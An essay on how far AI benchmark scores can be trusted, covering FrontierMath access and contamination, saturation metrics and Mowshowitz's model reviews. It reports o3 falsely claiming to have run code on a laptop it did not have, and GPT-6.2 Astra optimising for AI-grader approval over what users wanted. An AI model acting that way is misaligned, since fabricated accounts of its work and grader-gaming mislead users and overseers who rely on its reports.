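Epoch now discloses OpenAI's access alongside its results. Under the 2026 terms for the benchmark version Epoch used to test GPT-5.4, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the main collection and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch withholds the questions and answers for the other 20 from OpenAI, which largely meets Romer's objection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were among those 20. Epoch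 may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned.

The errors that Epoch corrected in June 2026 are unlikely to have inflated o3's score. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so such errors usually lower scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections and that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

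### What a quarter of the problems meant

If o3 really did solve a quarter of the problems, with a great deal of computation and no help from leaked answers, what that shows about its mathematical ability depends on which problems it solved, since the benchmark's three tiers ran from olympiad problems to research-level ones. Glazer's first reaction to the score was that o3 would "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, and easily win a gold medal.

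David Matolcsi, a former olympiad silver medallist, tested that expectation on o3-mini, which had scored higher than o3. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), he reports that the model could not solve any recent olympiad problem he knew of, and did worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had at about 15. One problem was to determine whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils solved it in the month it appeared, but o3-mini failed every time he asked.

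Matolcsi used the ordinary chat version, without OpenAI's long reasoning times, and he accepts that this may explain part of the difference. But he attributes most of it to the kind of problem. Olympiad problems require a proof, while FrontierMath problems require only a final answer. From his experience of choosing competition problems, he thinks it is surprisingly hard to write creative final-answer problems, and that many end up requiring background knowledge and careful calculation more than a new idea.

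The results by tier were also odd. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the research-level problems, barely below its 32% overall. When Epoch tested the model at medium effort, it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Contamination could explain OpenAI's flat pattern, because a memorised answer is as easy to recall for a hard problem as for an easy one. Longer reasoning could also explain it, as could research-level problems that turned out to have easy routes to the answer. Another contributor noted that the problems vary a lot in how guessable they are. That contributor had worked hard to make guessing useless, but Litt said he had not fully taken in the requirement that answers be hard to guess.

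Later models settled open problems in mathematics, so the weakness Matolcsi found did not last. Separately, he wrote that if the next model had scored 60%, he could not have told whether it had advanced by one school year or reached the level of a researcher.

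## What Mowshowitz thinks a benchmark score can show

In *AI #100*, the newsletter that also covered the FrontierMath funding, Mowshowitz wrote that as a general rule he doesn't "put much trust in benchmarks except as an upper bound", especially when the developer has no record of reliable reporting. He was discussing Kimi k1.5, a model just announced by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By Moonshot's own tests, it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reading images. Mowshowitz would wait until people had used the model.

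Under this rule, a score is an upper limit on how good a model can be in practice. A model that scores badly is probably poor, while one that scores well may be good in general or only good at the test.

### When a score is a ceiling

The rule makes sense because a developer can raise a score without making its model more useful. It can hill climb on the benchmark, as OpenAI could on FrontierMath, or publish only the comparisons that favor its model. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) that AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing, because their valuations rise when they report good results and don't fall when obscure academics question those results.

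Other factors can lower scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of some kind. Tuning it to the test adds 8 points, but a clumsy setup takes away 15, so it scores 53%, which is below its real ability. A score is an upper bound on ability only when the inflation is larger than the loss. That is likely when a company tests its own model, since it has a strong incentive to find the best setup. Outside testers may use an old model, a poor prompt or a faulty answer key.

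*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes another source of loss. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a safety filter kept some test prompts from reaching it, so most outside testers got refusals to those prompts. They could send the prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the score would then measure a mixture of two models. Or they could count the tasks as failures, but that would treat the filter's decisions as a lack of ability. The resulting lower score is still more realistic for a customer who would get the same refusals.

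Mowshowitz discussed a score that was too low in the same issue in which he gave his rule. Researchers had tested several language models on Seshat, a database of knowledge about past societies. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, got about 46% right, which an account that Robin Hanson passed on called "not much higher than random guessing". Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The writer Gwern replied that 46% is much higher than that, and asked how well human historians would do. The economist Tyler Cowen asked why anyone would test such an old model. Mowshowitz agreed with both. The researchers had also tested GPT-4o and small models from Meta and Google, but no reasoning model, although o1 was available by the time people discussed the result.

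He also thought the questions were ambiguous. One asks whether "leasing" was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a state called Funan II between 540 and 640 CE. The official explanation cites an inscription about land given to a temple, whose wording seems to imply that the owner kept some rights over it. Mowshowitz found this "pretty thin". Anthropic's Claude, with which he discussed the test, estimated that a historian who knew all the facts, but not how Seshat had classified them, would score 60–65%. If so, GPT-4 Turbo had covered between half and three-fifths of the distance from random guessing to the best score anyone could expect. A chatbot's guess after a couple of sample questions is weak evidence for the exact ceiling, but the questions look hard to answer from historical knowledge alone.

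Mowshowitz's rule of treating a score as an upper bound is therefore best understood as advice about developers' announcements, which is how he used it with Kimi k1.5. He doesn't apply it to every score.

### Judging by use or by revenue

Some people give benchmarks much less weight than he does. Samo Burja, who writes about institutions and technology, said he doesn't keep track of models beating benchmarks and learns more from seeing models applied to practical tasks. Evan Zimmerman agreed and said the most important measure was the revenue of AI companies and products.

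Mowshowitz accepted that revenue is the hardest measure to fake. But it lags, so anyone who waits for it will be "deeply late to all the parties". It also leaves out much of the value people get. DeepSeek was giving its model away, and most users of ChatGPT or Claude paid nothing or $20 a month, far less than he thought the service was worth to them.

He had more sympathy for Burja. He agreed that benchmarks can't show whether a model is useful in practice, but objected that looking at practical tasks measures how much people have applied a model, when the question is what it can do. He compared this to dismissing a 13-year-old for having no income, or an early start-up for having no useful product yet.

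This is a good argument against adoption figures, but Burja's proposal doesn't depend on them. A tester can give a new model real work on the day it comes out, without waiting for customers to find a use for it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a reason to do so. Benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean tasks with definite endings, and high scores on those tasks have outpaced AI's economic effects. The article suggests giving up some rigour to test messier work.

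Mowshowitz's alternative is to "look at the inputs and outputs, pay attention", and work out from the details what kind of thing the model is. Other people with access to the model can check parts of this. In *AI #96*, he tried two demonstrations of new Google models that others had admired. One "did not replicate when I tried it", while the other, a trick question about an integer whose square is between 15 and 30, worked for him too.

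His overall verdict on a model is much harder to check. It depends on his own use and the reactions he reads, and someone who does different work might reach the opposite conclusion. He quotes his sources at length, which helps, but he doesn't sample them systematically. Adamczewski and Bloom report a similar problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In a 2026 lecture about AI's successes in mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures, often without saying how many attempts they made, what they spent or how much they helped the model. The same is true of most posts about a new chatbot. They can reveal a strength or fault that no benchmark covers, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs.

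Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes, as a compromise, entering AI work in contests and review processes that people already use to judge each other. The test might be whether a model can win a best-paper award or publish a law review article. This would test practical work, as Burja wants, and the judges would be outside the company that made the model.

### Do all benchmarks get solved?

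Even a sound benchmark can become saturated. The day after OpenAI announced o3, Epoch said it would add a fourth tier to FrontierMath. Teams of up to three mathematicians would spend six weeks on each problem. Elliot Glazer wanted problems so hard that solving them would show the ability of "an entire top mathematics department", and he called the tier the next and possibly final step. In *o3, Oh My*, Mowshowitz joked that Tier 5 could be problems that nobody knows how to solve, "since anything on a benchmark inevitably gets solved".

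The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (2026). It solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. GPT-6 Astra was tested on the version Epoch corrected in June 2026, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise.

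Epoch has since built something close to Mowshowitz's Tier 5. It runs a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems, and in 2026 added FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose them from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the test needs no answer key. Greg Burnham writes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that each model must work within a fixed budget.

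Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the others scored zero. By then AI had settled several well-known open questions. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in July a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The low scores are compatible with these results because the benchmark counts failures as well as successes, and because a developer trying to solve a famous problem can spend far more than $300. GPT-6 Astra might also score above 3% with a larger budget.

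It is too early to know whether these problems will "inevitably" get solved too. On existing benchmarks Mowshowitz exaggerated, but saturation is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. For each one they took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and compared the gap with its standard error, SE:

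R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 when the gap is much larger than chance would explain. The researchers count 0.7 or above as high.

The standard error depends on the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues made the cautious choice to use the square root of that number, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 87%. They would treat the test as if it had 20 questions, which gives an index of 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 400 questions the index would be 0.17, which is low. When they tried both methods, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on using the square root.

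Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the age trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but that partly follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

The study also compared ways of making a test last. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example. They are cautious about this because the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older on average. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. If private and public tests were equally likely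 to saturate, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four had done so.

A better reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a test useful for long is that models can still improve. Hiding the questions stops models from memorising the answers, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. Epoch withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra still scored almost full marks on the tier. Secrecy made that result easier to believe, but the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Saturation isn't a failure if the test was sound, since it may mean that models have mastered the task.

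Replacing saturated tests may still be worthwhile. In Epoch AI's conversation *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker asks critics to imagine having no benchmarks at all, and argues that if every test but one were saturated, that one would be extremely valuable.

### The rule in his model reviews

Mowshowitz was already following his rule in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3 model. The model's reported scores were close to Claude Sonnet's, and DeepSeek said it had spent only about $6 million on training. Mowshowitz wrote that v3 would be a "rather stunning success" if it performed "halfway as well as its evals", but that nobody knows how good a model is until people have used it heavily. Four weeks later, DeepSeek's reasoning model, r1, was his first choice for a large share of his questions. His doubts about what DeepSeek could build had clearly shrunk, though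 this doesn't confirm v3's scores, since r1 was a different model.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by an experimental Gemini model that had reached the top of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. He saw little eagerness to use it in practice. But he said he would rather use it than GPT-4o, so its score had some meaning.

The released version of o3 came first on four Scale AI leaderboards in April 2025, including one for honesty under pressure. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz expected to use o3 for most of his work, but warned that it made things up far more often than earlier models. OpenAI's own tests had found the same. Transluce, a research group, then examined more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version. In 71 of them, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop, although it had no laptop and no tool for running code.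 This strongly supports reading scores cautiously, since a model that led an honesty benchmark was claiming to have done things it had not.

The review also contains evidence against reading scores as an upper bound. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI told people to "ignore literally all the benchmarks" because o3's most important feature was its use of tools, which made it "way more useful". McLaughlin had an interest in praising the model, but Mowshowitz agreed about the tools. In this respect, o3 was more useful in practice than its scores indicated.

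Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best overall scores of any model when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* (2026). It earned all 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and about 70% on OSWorld v2, a test of operating a computer that was only a few weeks old. Mowshowitz judged that it matched or slightly beat Claude Fable on benchmarks, at a lower cost. His title compares it unfavourably with Mythos, Anthropic's restricted-access model. One developer he quoted used Opus 5 for routine code changes but still used Fable for bigger and longer projects.

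Later rankings weakly support this preference. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Opus 5.5 scored 59 points, behind models from OpenAI and Google. Both Claude models were newer versions by then, so the ranking can't show whether the original Opus 5 was as good as its scores suggested.

Reports from users can have the same bias as company benchmarks. One of the most enthusiastic early reactions Mowshowitz collected in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* came from Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's own coding tool. Cherny called Fable 5 the biggest improvement he had felt since Claude Opus 4.5. He may well have been right, but a reader who waits for users' opinions may still be relying on people who work for the developer.

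The gap between scores and verdict is widest in Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 27 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for users' hardest projects. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second overall, behind Fable 5.2, and first on tests of robotics and of scientific research by AI agents. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that the model has "very high intelligence" but found "very low wisdom". He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems and still fail to understand what the user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had in mind. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative.

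OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly conceded the point when he said the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". On GDPx, however, a test run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who considered Astra "pretty misaligned", responded that "the alignment of alignment metrics leaves much to be desired". The score and his view could both be right, because a model can protect private data and still misread its instructions. His review is too recent for later evidence to have tested that view.

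When Kimi k1.5 was announced in January 2025, he questioned whether a high score reflected real ability at all. By late 2026 he took Astra's ability for granted and complained instead about qualities that the main benchmarks don't measure well. This change makes it easier to defend reading a score as an upper bound, since a model can always disappoint its users in some way that no test covers. Evidence against that reading has to come from models that turn out more useful than their scores suggested, as o3 did with its tools.
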